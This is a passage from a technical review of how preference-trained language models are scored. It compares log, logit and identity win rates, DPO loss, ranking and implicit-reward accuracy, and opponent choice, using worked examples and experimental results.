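| B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.60 | 0.20 |

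B has a higher ordinary win rate than A and a much higher log-win rate, but A has the higher logit-win rate. The log-win rate is the logarithm of the geometric mean of a model's win probabilities, so it ranks these models by their chance of winning on both prompts, which is 0.05 for A and 0.30 for B. The logit-win rate ranks them by the product of their odds instead. A's odds of 99 to 1 on the first prompt more than make up for its odds of 1 to 19 on the second.

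The logit result is fragile because A leads only if its preference probability on the first prompt is above about 0.966. At 0.95, its logit-win rate would be zero and B would lead on all three scores. Even with 100 labels on the first prompt's pair of responses, the standard error at 0.95 is 2.2 percentage points, so an evaluator could easily rank A and B in the wrong order.

Some comparisons don't depend on $h$. If A's and B's preference probabilities are each sorted from lowest to highest, and each of A's is at least as high as the corresponding one of B's, then A scores at least as well as B under every increasing function. Otherwise the choice of $h$ can change the ranking. For any two functions that differ by more than a scale factor and a constant, there is a pair of models that they rank in opposite orders.

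### Arguments for particular functions

Azar and colleagues made the choice of function part of a general training objective, which they call Ψ-preference optimization. It trains a model $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is an h-win rate against an opponent $\mu$, with $\Psi$ in the role of $h$, although Azar and colleagues also allow $\Psi$ to be flat in places. The second term penalizes moving away from the reference model, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The parameter $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. They proved that when $\Psi$ is the logit and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this objective has the same optimal model as RLHF and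 DPO.

The objection to logit is that a small increase in a probability near 1 brings the same reward as a much larger increase near one half. In the simplest example, there are two responses and raters always prefer the first. The reference and the opponent each give both responses equally often. The logit of the preference probability is infinite, so the optimal model always gives the first response, however strong the penalty. With the identity in place of logit, the two responses have average preference probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, and the optimal model gives the first with probability $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$. That is 0.62 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.99 at $\tau = 0.1$, so the penalty still affects the model.

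Small samples of preference labels are often unanimous, even though real preferences rarely are. If 80% of raters prefer a response, three independent labels will all favour it 51% of the time, giving an estimated probability of 1. Azar and colleagues therefore chose the identity function for their training method.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, share the objection but recommend log. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a reference response, and they want the trained model to give each response in proportion to

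$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{1/\gamma}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\gamma$ is the weight on the KL penalty. Training on a utility $u$ with this penalty has the optimum $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\gamma}$. The two expressions match when $u = \log p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$.

Suppose two responses beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. With $\gamma = 1$, training on the logits of these probabilities raises the frequency of the better response relative to the other by a factor of about 10, while training on their logs raises it by a factor of about 1.01. A reward model is unlikely to distinguish such responses reliably, so the larger factor mostly amplifies its errors.

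They also use log to combine several qualities. Suppose one response has a 0.9 probability of being good on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness, while another has 0.45 and 0.99. The logits sum to 4.39 for both responses, but the log probabilities sum to log 0.81 for the first and log 0.45 for the second. The products of the probabilities, 0.81 and 0.45, are the chances that each response is good in both respects, if the two judgments are independent for a given prompt and response.

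Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of PaLM 2 with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The reference was a canned refusal for harmlessness and the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards on each prompt for helpfulness. When they trained for both qualities together, the log transform gave larger improvements than raw rewards at every penalty strength.

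This is good evidence for using log as a training signal, but weaker evidence for using it as an evaluation score. Log appears in the derivation because it cancels the exponential that the KL penalty introduces, and evaluation has no such penalty. Wang and colleagues judged the trained models by ordinary win rates. The argument about combining qualities still applies to evaluation if one wants a response to be good in every respect.

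### Scoring from single labels

Most comparison data contain one label per pair of responses, and from such data an evaluator can compute only the ordinary win rate. Let $\ell$ be the label, equal to 1 with probability $p$ and to 0 otherwise. Applying $h$ to the label and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[h(\ell)] = p\,h(1) + (1-p)\,h(0) = h(0) + \big(h(1) - h(0)\big)\,p$$

The result is a linear function of $p$ for any $h$ that is finite at 0 and 1. Its average over the data is the ordinary win rate multiplied by a constant, plus another constant. Log and logit are not finite at both 0 and 1. With log, a single loss makes the score minus infinity. With logit, a win counts as plus infinity and a loss as minus infinity, so data that contain both have no defined average.

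A cleverer formula does not help, because the only functions of $p$ that $n$ yes-or-no labels can estimate without bias, meaning correctly on average, are polynomials of degree at most $n$. *V-ECE* (2026) includes a proof of this classical result, which it credits to the mathematician Paul Halmos. With one label, only linear functions of $p$ can be estimated without bias.

With two labels on the same pair of responses, a metric can use $p^2$, the chance that both raters prefer the model's response, or $1 - (1-p)^2$, the chance that at least one does. Both functions increase with $p$, but they rank the example models differently. Model A scores higher under $p^2$ (0.49 versus 0.30), while B scores higher under $1 - (1-p)^2$ (0.80 versus 0.55).

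Log and logit are not polynomials, so no fixed number of labels gives an unbiased estimate of either. The obvious estimate of $\log p$, the logarithm of the share of wins, is minus infinity whenever the model wins none. For A's response on the second prompt, that happens 60% of the time with ten labels. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) describes a common fix, which adds 1 to both the number of wins and the number of labels. For the same response and ten labels, the fixed estimate averages −2.08 when the true value is −3.00, so weak responses look better than they are. This bias is present on every prompt, so adding prompts does not remove it, and only more labels per pair reduce it.

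One way round the problem is to let the number of labels vary. In inverse binomial sampling, the evaluator keeps asking raters about the same pair until the model has won $r$ times. If this takes $N$ labels, then

$$-\left(\frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{r+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N-1}\right)$$

is an unbiased estimate of $\log p$, and the sum is zero when $N = r$. If the second win comes on the fifth label, the estimate is $-(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)$, or −1.08. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) extends the method to logit by estimating $\log p$ and $\log(1-p)$ separately. The cost is high at the extremes. With $r = 2$, A's response on the first prompt would need 200 labels on average, because only one rater in a hundred prefers the opponent's.

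The alternative is to fit a model that predicts the preference probability and apply $h$ to its predictions. *Judging with Confidence* reports that most existing datasets have too few labels per pair for reliable estimates, so its experiments used up to ten votes per pair from a language model. Its best Gemma-based judge had a mean squared error of 0.076 against those votes, or a typical error of about 0.28. Some of that is noise in the votes, but even half that error could turn a probability of 0.05 into 0.19 and raise its log from −3.0 to −1.7.

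Logit is infinite at 0 and 1, so predictions of exactly 0 or 1 need a further fix. *Judging with Confidence* limits probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 when it trains judges with a logarithmic reward. An evaluator could do the same before applying logit, but the score would then depend on the limits chosen. If raters always preferred A's response on the first prompt, A's logit-win rate would be 1.98 with those limits and 0.83 with limits of 0.01 and 0.99.

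### Average reward

Average reward is the most widely used relative of the logit-win rate. Under the Bradley-Terry model the logit of a preference probability is the difference between two rewards, so averaging over the data gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{logit} p(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,y_0)]$$

Azar and colleagues used this step to connect their framework to RLHF. The last term depends on the prompts and the opponent but not on the model being scored, so average reward is the logit-win rate plus a constant, and the two rank models in the same order. In the example with responses a, b and c, the model has an average reward of 1.59 and the opponent 0.46, so the logit-win rate is 1.13.

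The evaluator has to take logits before averaging. A developer might instead train a classifier to predict whether a response wins against a randomly drawn opponent, and use the logit of its prediction as a reward. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that this logit differs from the Bradley-Terry reward, and derives only a lower bound for it, equal to the Bradley-Terry reward minus a constant. In the example, the rewards of a and c differ by 2.60, but the logits of their overall chances of winning differ by 2.30.

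Preference comparisons determine the rewards on each prompt only up to a constant, so rewards have no common zero point across prompts. This doesn't affect a comparison of two models' average rewards on the same prompt distribution, because the constants shift both averages equally. It does matter when someone compares average rewards from different sets of prompts or reads a single reward as a measure of quality.

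*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) fixes the scale by replacing each reward with the probability that a fresh response from the same model would have a lower reward. It calls the result a win rate, but its scale differs from that of the ordinary win rate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a higher reward means only that more than half of raters prefer the response, but the transformation counts this as a certain win. In effect, $h$ jumps from 0 to 1 at one half, so a response that 51% of raters prefer counts as much as one that 99% prefer. This breaks preference-consistency, which requires $h$ to increase everywhere. In the example, response b has an average preference probability of 0.50 against the opponent, but the transformation would give it 0.65, with a tie counted as half.

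### When no rewards fit the preferences

The link between average reward and the logit-win rate depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose three responses form a cycle, in which raters prefer the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each with probability 0.7. If the data contain each pair equally often, every response wins 70% of its comparisons with one of the other responses and 30% with the other, so it wins half of its comparisons overall.

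At the best fit, the predicted number of wins for each response must equal the actual number. Equal rewards achieve this because they predict that every comparison is even. The fitting loss is convex, so the only other solutions add a constant to all three rewards. Every model therefore has the same average reward. Yet a model that always gives the first response wins 70% of the time against one that always gives the second. Its true logit-win rate is 0.85, but the fitted rewards imply zero.

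The problem can occur without a cycle. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 95% prefer b to c. A majority prefers a to each of the others. But if each pair is compared equally often, b wins more comparisons in total because it beats c by such a large margin, and the fitted rewards are 1.13 for a, 1.35 for b and 0 for c. A model that always gives b therefore has a higher average reward than one that always gives a, even though 60% of raters prefer a to b.

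An evaluator can avoid this by working with pairwise preference probabilities instead of fitting rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a training method that does this, Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for the model with the highest worst-case win rate across opponents. The method uses the preference probabilities unchanged, but an evaluator could apply another function to them first. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out which functions preserve majority preferences. If most raters prefer one response to each of the others, any increasing function leads to that response.

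When no such response exists, they ask that the trained model stay within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. For continuous functions and preferences without exact ties, this requires

$$h(p) + h(1-p) = 2\,h(1/2)$$

The identity and logit satisfy this condition, but log does not. Suppose three responses beat one another in a cycle, each time with probability 0.99, and each of them beats a fourth response with probability 0.51. The Smith set contains only the first three. With log, the choice with the best worst case is always to give the fourth, because it never loses by much. The trained model then gives a response that a majority ranks below every alternative, though some developers might prefer that behaviour.

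### The best model and the ranking of weaker models

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, a generative model that maximizes the h-win rate for one strictly increasing $h$ maximizes it for all of them, against any opponent (Zhang and Ranganath, Proposition 4.1). The result assumes that rewards are finite and that the family of available models includes the best possible ones.

A higher reward raises a response's chance of winning against every opposing response. The response with the highest reward therefore has the highest value of $h$ in every comparison. The best model always gives that response, or chooses freely among those tied for the highest reward.

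The proposition does not extend to the ranking of weaker models. The preference probabilities of models A and B fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the opponent's reward set to zero on each prompt and the logits as the rewards of the other responses. Even so, the order of A and B depends on $h$. A third model that gives A's response on the first prompt and B's on the second beats both on all three scores, with a win rate of 0.77, a log-win rate of −0.30 and a logit-win rate of 2.40. But if the developer's model family contains only A and B, the best available model also depends on $h$.

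The result also fails when training includes a KL penalty. The optimal model then gives each response with probability proportional to its frequency in the reference model times $e^{\bar h/\beta}$, where $\bar h$ is the response's average transformed preference probability and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. In the example with responses a, b and c, if the opponent is also the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, the frequency of the best response, a, rises from 0.10 to 0.14 with the identity, 0.19 with log and 0.54 with logit. Much of this difference comes from scale, since logits span a wider range than probabilities and the same penalty restrains them less.

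### Training results with the three functions

Zhang and Ranganath compared the three functions in training and found that none did consistently better. They used Pythia-2.8b, an open language model, with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and with OpenAssistant, which ranks several replies to each prompt. For each dataset, they fine-tuned the model on the responses, then trained it by reinforcement learning with the fine-tuned version as both reference and opponent.

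A judge model relabelled the data and later scored the results. During training, the preference probabilities came from a reward model, a second judge that did not assume the Bradley-Terry model, or the scoring judge itself. With four penalty weights from 0.001 to 1, this makes 12 settings per dataset. The final score was the ordinary win rate over the starting model on 100 test prompts, the same for every model. Their results, averaged over the 12 settings, are as follows:

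| Dataset | Function | Average win rate | Settings in which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Identity | 62% | 8 |
| Anthropic | Log | 46% | 0 |
| Anthropic | Logit | 57% | 4 |
| OpenAssistant | Identity | 57% | 2 |
| OpenAssistant | Log | 60% | 5 |
| OpenAssistant | Logit | 56% | 5 |

The identity was best in 10 of the 24 settings, logit in 9 and log in 5. Log did worst on the Anthropic data, where it often left the model worse than before training, but best on the other dataset. Across all the results, statistical tests detected no difference between any two functions, with p-values between 0.54 and 0.87. Training loss was strongly associated with the final win rate, which suggests that optimizing the objective well mattered more than the choice of objective.

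The experiment provides little evidence about which function makes the best score. The final evaluation used the ordinary win rate for every model, including those trained to maximize something else. The judge's probabilities were also unusually extreme, because Zhang and Ranganath multiplied its logits by five to imitate more opinionated raters. This scaling raised a probability of 0.60 to 0.88 and moved many comparisons into the range where the three functions differ most.

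Another test shows how noisy the training was. Subtracting the opponent's average reward in the RLHF objective does not change the optimal model, but the win rates differed with and without it. On the Anthropic data with the weakest penalty, the win rate was 70% without the subtraction and 52% with it. On OpenAssistant with a penalty weight of 0.1, it was 67% without the subtraction and 73% with it.

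## Scores computed on stored response pairs

Win rate and its transformations average over responses that the model generates. Researchers also score models by computing the probability a model assigns to each response in a stored pair, which requires no generation. The usual scores of this kind are ranking accuracy, implicit reward accuracy, preference margin and DPO loss. All four take little compute, but a model can do well on all of them and still generate text that raters almost never prefer.

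### Definitions

Each stored record has a prompt $x$, the response $y_w$ that the rater preferred and the other response $y_l$. Ranking accuracy is the share of the $N$ records in which the model $\pi$ gives the preferred response more probability:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}\big[\pi(y_w \mid x) > \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Implicit reward accuracy makes the same comparison after dividing by the probabilities of the reference model:

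$$\frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} > \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

Preference margin is the average difference in log probability:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum \big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

DPO loss, for which lower is better, is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

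The two accuracies can disagree. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the other response 10%, and training changes these to 4% and 8%. The implicit reward is now higher for the preferred response, but the model is still twice as likely to generate the other one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because users receive samples from $\pi$, not the ratio.

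Papers also differ in how they score ties. Chen and colleagues count a tie as correct, whereas *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives it half credit. The choice affects the reference model, whose implicit rewards are all zero, so every pair is a tie. With half credit, its implicit reward accuracy is 50%.

Length affects ranking accuracy and preference margin. A language model generates text one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer texts tend to have lower probability. Raters, however, usually prefer the longer response. An evaluator can divide each log probability by the response's length, but Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to generate text from these normalized probabilities.

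Preference margin also has no upper limit. If training lowers the probability of a rejected response from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-40}$, the margin on that pair rises by 46, even though the model already had practically no chance of giving that response.

These scores take little compute because a language model can calculate the probability of an existing response in a single pass instead of generating a response token by token. They also need no new labels, and the same model and pairs give the same score apart from rounding. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ranking accuracy to measure the preferences reflected in the model's probabilities, and a reward model's scores on generated answers to measure the text it produces. Researchers score image generators similarly. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion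 Models* (2025) reports implicit reward accuracy on 5,000 stored image pairs as well as win rates.

### Responses missing from the data

A score computed on a stored pair measures how a model ranks those two responses, but not how often the model gives either of them. An appendix to the paper by Zhang and Ranganath describes a model that ranks two good responses correctly but nearly always gives a third, bad one.

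Raters prefer response a to b with probability 0.7, and they prefer either one to c with probability 0.98. The opponent gives a 60% of the time and b 40% of the time. It also serves as the reference model, and it supplied the stored responses, so c never appears in the data. Each record carries the majority's label, which means that a is always the preferred response. With β equal to 1, the scores are as follows:

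| Model | Probabilities of a, b, c | Ranking accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy | Preference margin | DPO loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Model 1 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.97 | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.56 | 3% |
| Model 2 | 0.45, 0.55, 0 | 0% | 0% | −0.20 | 1.04 | 47% |
| Model 3 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.56 | 51% |

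Model 1 beats Model 2 on every stored-pair score but loses to the opponent 97% of the time. Using individual labels instead of the majority label would not change which model scores better. Model 1 would have a ranking accuracy of 70% and a loss of 0.65, compared with 30% and 0.86 for Model 2.

Models 1 and 3 score the same in all four columns because they both produce a and b in a two-to-one ratio. Only this ratio affects a model's score on these data, so adding more pairs from the same source could not separate them.

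Ranking accuracy violates prevalence-consistency. A model that answers as Model 1 half the time and as Model 2 the other half gives response a with probability 0.235 and response b with probability 0.28. Its ranking accuracy is 0%, but prevalence-consistency requires it to be 50%, the average of the two models' scores.

Training can push a model towards this kind of failure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give an example with three responses and two records, in which two raters disagree about which of the first two responses is better. Any model that gives those two responses equal probability minimizes the DPO loss, including one that almost always gives the third. They also trained a small neural network on a toy problem with one recorded preference between two sequences of actions. During training,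 the probability of both sequences fell, and the network put substantial probability on some sequences outside the data.

An evaluator can sometimes turn stored comparisons into a win rate by reweighting them. If the stored responses came from a known distribution $\mu$ and the opposing responses came from the opponent, the evaluator gives each record the weight $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the response that stands in for the model's. For Model 2, the weights are 0.75 for a and 1.375 for b, and the weighted average is 47%, the correct win rate. For Model 1, the average weight is 0.03 when it should be 1, a sign that the data lack 97% of what the model generates. With long texts, most weights are close to zero and a few are enormous, so the method works only for models close to the one that supplied the data.

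### DPO loss on fresh samples

The obvious remedy is to collect new pairs, each with one response from the model and one from the opponent. Even then, Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate, which is how often raters choose the model's responses. The loss measures how well the model's implicit rewards predict the raters' choices, and those predictions can be bad even when the model's responses are excellent.

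In the example from the first section, raters preferred a to b with probability 0.9 and b to c with probability 0.6, and the opponent gave a, b and c with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. A model that always gives a has the highest possible win rate, 87%. But with the opponent as the reference and β equal to 1, its DPO loss is infinite, because its implicit rewards put zero probability on a rater preferring b to a, and one rater in ten does. If the model instead gives b and c one time in a million each, and a otherwise, its loss is 1.26. The opponent has a lower loss, 0.69, although it wins only half the time.

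One could reply that DPO was never meant to maximize win rate alone, since its objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. A model that always gives a has moved a long way. Zhang and Ranganath therefore constructed a second comparison, in which the model with the lower loss is worse on both counts:

| Model | Probabilities of a, b, c | DPO loss | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
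|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.693 | 0.87 |
| Second | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.708 | 0.86 |

(Their paper gives the second win rate as 0.70.)

The second model nearly always gives one of the two better responses, whereas the first gives c a third of the time. The first model still has the lower loss, and the comparison between b and c shows why. 60% of raters prefer b to c. The second model's implicit rewards predict 97%, and the first model's predict 15%, which gets the order wrong. Yet the average loss on this pair is 1.22 for the first model and 1.44 for the second, because the second model's extreme overconfidence adds more to the loss than the first model's moderate error.

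Pairs of identical responses account for another part of the gap. Each adds log 2, or 0.69, to the total loss before averaging, and they are more common for the second model. Without them the losses would be 0.56 and 0.62, so they don't explain the reversal.

The difference in win rate is only 1.5 percentage points. The example proves that the loss can be misleading on both counts, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in real training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO has no theoretical guarantee on how a decrease in loss raises the expected reward.

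### Measurements from 2024

Two studies from 2024 tested how these scores relate to win rate in trained language models. Chen and colleagues, including Zhang and Ranganath, first measured the ranking accuracy of open chat models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, using 1,000 examples sampled from each of several preference datasets. Most of the models scored below 60%.

On one dataset with several labels per pair, the accuracies of four such models were between 40% and 42%, or 53% and 54% after normalizing for length. The labels also allowed them to work out what perfect training would have achieved. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_w$ and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimal DPO or RLHF model satisfies

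$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is about 4,800, enough to correct all but severe errors in the reference model. Without length normalization, the median accuracy over a range of β values would have been between 93% and 99%. Actual training stopped far short of this optimum. A Pythia 2.8B model trained with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data had corrected fewer than 10% of its initially wrong rankings by the time its validation loss was lowest.

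The loss formula shows why the loss can fall so much without changing the rankings. Let $c = \log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big)$, which is positive when the reference model ranks the pair incorrectly. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is $\beta \log\big(\pi(y_w \mid x)/\pi(y_l \mid x)\big) + \beta c$. The trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when the first term is at least zero, which means the loss on that pair is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$.

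Suppose the two responses differ only in that the preferred one is 50 tokens longer, and each extra token halves its probability. Then $c$ is about 35. With β at 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.03 before the ranking changes, so training can reduce the loss on the pair by 90% without changing ranking accuracy.

Chen and colleagues then followed a Pythia 2.8B model through DPO training and measured its win rate on 500 responses, with GPT-4 as the judge. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Once the model's weights moved far enough from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling then, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed the decline. In a second experiment, they varied the weight of the reference model in the loss from zero to twice the normal value, and the two scores moved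 together more closely when that weight was larger.

This pattern fits the example with Models 1 to 3. If the starting model supplied the stored responses, a model that has barely changed from it still generates similar ones, so its rankings give some information about its output. They become less informative as the model changes further.

Rafailov and colleagues compared many training runs instead of following one. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC. IPO and SLiC replace DPO's $-\log\sigma(u)$ with $(u-1)^2$ and $\max(0, 1-u)$, respectively. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset.

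For DPO and SLiC, implicit reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and the correlation disappeared within each model size. Training loss predicted win rate no better. Many of the runs allowed to move furthest from the reference model reached their highest win rate after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

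The two studies are compatible. Ranking accuracy can track win rate for a while within one run, but it may not do so across runs with different settings, because training has changed those models by different amounts and in different directions. Both studies used small models and a single language model as judge, so they left open whether the problem would persist in newer models.

### Newer evidence

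The most detailed recent test gives a similar answer. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and β. They asked whether the loss on held-out pairs identifies the best combination. Their comparison was with four chat benchmarks, in which a judge model evaluates generated answers, and seven benchmarks that mostly test fixed skills such as mathematics. The table gives average rank correlations, signed so that a positive number means that lower loss goes with better results:

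| Model size (parameters) | Loss and chat benchmarks | Loss and fixed benchmarks | One chat benchmark and another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −0.19 | −0.18 | 0.47 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| 4 billion | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 8 billion | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| 14 billion | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.63 |

Held-out loss helps somewhat to predict chat performance, but at every size one chat benchmark predicted another better than the loss did. Across all sizes, the correlation between the loss and the combined chat score was 0.18.

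Choosing the combination with the lowest loss worked badly. On a scale where the best available combination scores 0 and the worst scores 1, this choice averaged 0.62 for chat. A random choice would average 0.5 if results were spread evenly between best and worst. At 4 billion parameters, the best combination would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst ones were worse than the model before DPO training.

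Some of the failure comes from comparing losses across values of β, because the same model has a different loss at each β. For example, if a model has raised the log probability of the preferred response by 5 more than that of the other response, its loss is 0.67 when β is 0.01 and 0.60 when β is 0.04. Mahadik and colleagues therefore also ranked learning rates separately for each β, but the correlation with overall benchmark performance still varied from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes. These correlations are noisy because the grid common to all sizes had only three learning rates for each β.

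The result for the smallest model deserves less weight than the others. At that size, the combination with the lowest loss was the worst for chat, but two judge models disagreed about which combinations were good. Their rankings had a correlation of −0.27, compared with 0.90 or more at the larger sizes. Each combination had a single training run, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

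Work on agents, which carry out tasks over several steps, gives similar evidence. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared three versions of a training set for supervised fine-tuning, which uses example responses and no preference pairs. Held-out loss was lowest near step 600 for all three. Task accuracy also peaked there for one version, but it was highest at step 1,396 for the other two. This is supporting evidence at most, because the loss is different and the study evaluated only four checkpoints.

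Implicit reward accuracy and win rate sometimes agree. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* reports a modified training method that raised an image generator's average win rate, as judged by reward models, from about 69% to 79%. The method's implicit reward accuracy was above 60%, higher than that of existing methods. One improved method is weak evidence of a general relationship, because it may improve both scores without either predicting the other.

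### Diagnosis and checkpoint selection

The best argument for using stored pairs is that win rates have their own problems. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) reported win rates judged by GPT-4 Turbo, but added preference margins because win rates depend on how the model samples its responses and on the judge. A preference margin has neither source of variability, and its labels can come directly from people. With the 425 test examples used in that evaluation, a win rate near one half has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points.

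Comparing margins across groups of raters showed that, on two datasets with information about raters' education, groups with few comparisons tended to have lower margins than the overall average. This analysis used stored labels, so the raters did not have to be recruited again to judge new responses. The margins measure how well the model's probabilities match each group's past choices, but not how much the group's members would like the model's own answers.

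Stored pairs can also help find faults in training. If the loss on the training pairs does not fall, the learning rate may be too low or the labels may be reversed. Before training starts, an evaluator can compute the threshold derived above, $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, to identify pairs that the model is unlikely to learn.

The implicit reward of the preferred response alone can show damage that is not visible in the margin, because the margin grows whenever the rejected response loses more probability than the preferred one, even if both become less likely. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 DPO configurations on simulated customer-service tasks. One configuration reduced the score on banking tasks to 0.01. Across the configurations, a positive implicit reward for the correct response was a better sign of a good checkpoint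 than either margin or accuracy.

That rule does not apply to every task. In the summarization experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, win rates at first improved as the average implicit reward of the preferred summaries became more negative, and fell only after the reward had dropped further. A likely reason is that a post has many good summaries, so a model can shift probability from a stored summary to others that are just as good. A customer-service agent, by contrast, often has only one correct action to take.

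The evidence favours generating responses when choosing a checkpoint or comparing models. Zhang and Ranganath recommend selecting DPO checkpoints by a measure other than loss, such as win rate. They add that the mismatch between loss and win rate helps explain why developers often stop training after one pass through the data, well before validation loss shows overfitting.

Developers can reduce noise in the win rate by making more comparisons. With 500 independent comparisons per checkpoint, the difference between two win rates near one half has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, and with 2,000 it is 1.6. More stored pairs also make ranking accuracy more precise, but they don't bring it any closer to the win rate. More comparisons don't remove a judge model's systematic errors either, so a developer still needs some human labels for important decisions.

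Compute is a more serious consideration. Mahadik and colleagues used 3,395 GPU-hours on evaluation, including intermediate checkpoints and two judges, compared with 8,454 on training. They found that training each candidate briefly and evaluating its responses can narrow the choice with less compute. After about 30% of training, the ranking of candidates across all benchmarks correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90. The correlation was lowest for the largest model, so at that scale it is safer to keep several candidates running.

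## The choice of opponent

Generating fresh responses avoids the problems of stored pairs, but the evaluator must then choose whose responses to compare them with. Proposition 3.3 does not settle this choice, because the win rate against any fixed opponent meets both of Zhang and Ranganath's conditions. Two evaluators who use the same prompts and raters and meet both conditions can therefore still rank the same two models in opposite orders if they choose different opponents.

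### Two models with no fixed order

This can happen even when the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences between responses exactly. Suppose there is one prompt. Model A gives a response with reward 3 half the time and a response with reward −3 the other half, while model B always gives a response with reward 0. Their win rates depend on the reward of the opponent's response:

| Opponent's reward | Model A | Model B |
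|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Models A and B have the same average reward, and each wins half the time in a direct match. Against the strong opponent, B wins only 12% of the time, whereas A's good response wins 73% of the time. Against the weak opponent, B nearly always wins, but A's bad response loses 73% of the time. A strong opponent favours a model that is sometimes excellent, and a weak one favours a model that is reliably adequate. The best possible model does not depend on the opponent (Proposition 4.1), but that does not help an evaluator choose between A and B.

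Averaging logits removes the dependence, because a change of opponent then shifts every model's score equally. With several prompts, only the logit and its rescaled versions have this property. The odds, $p/(1-p)$, come close. They equal $e^{r(x,y)}$ times $e^{-r(x,y_0)}$, so on a single prompt the opponent only multiplies every score by the same constant. But the constant differs between prompts, so the opponent affects how much each prompt counts.

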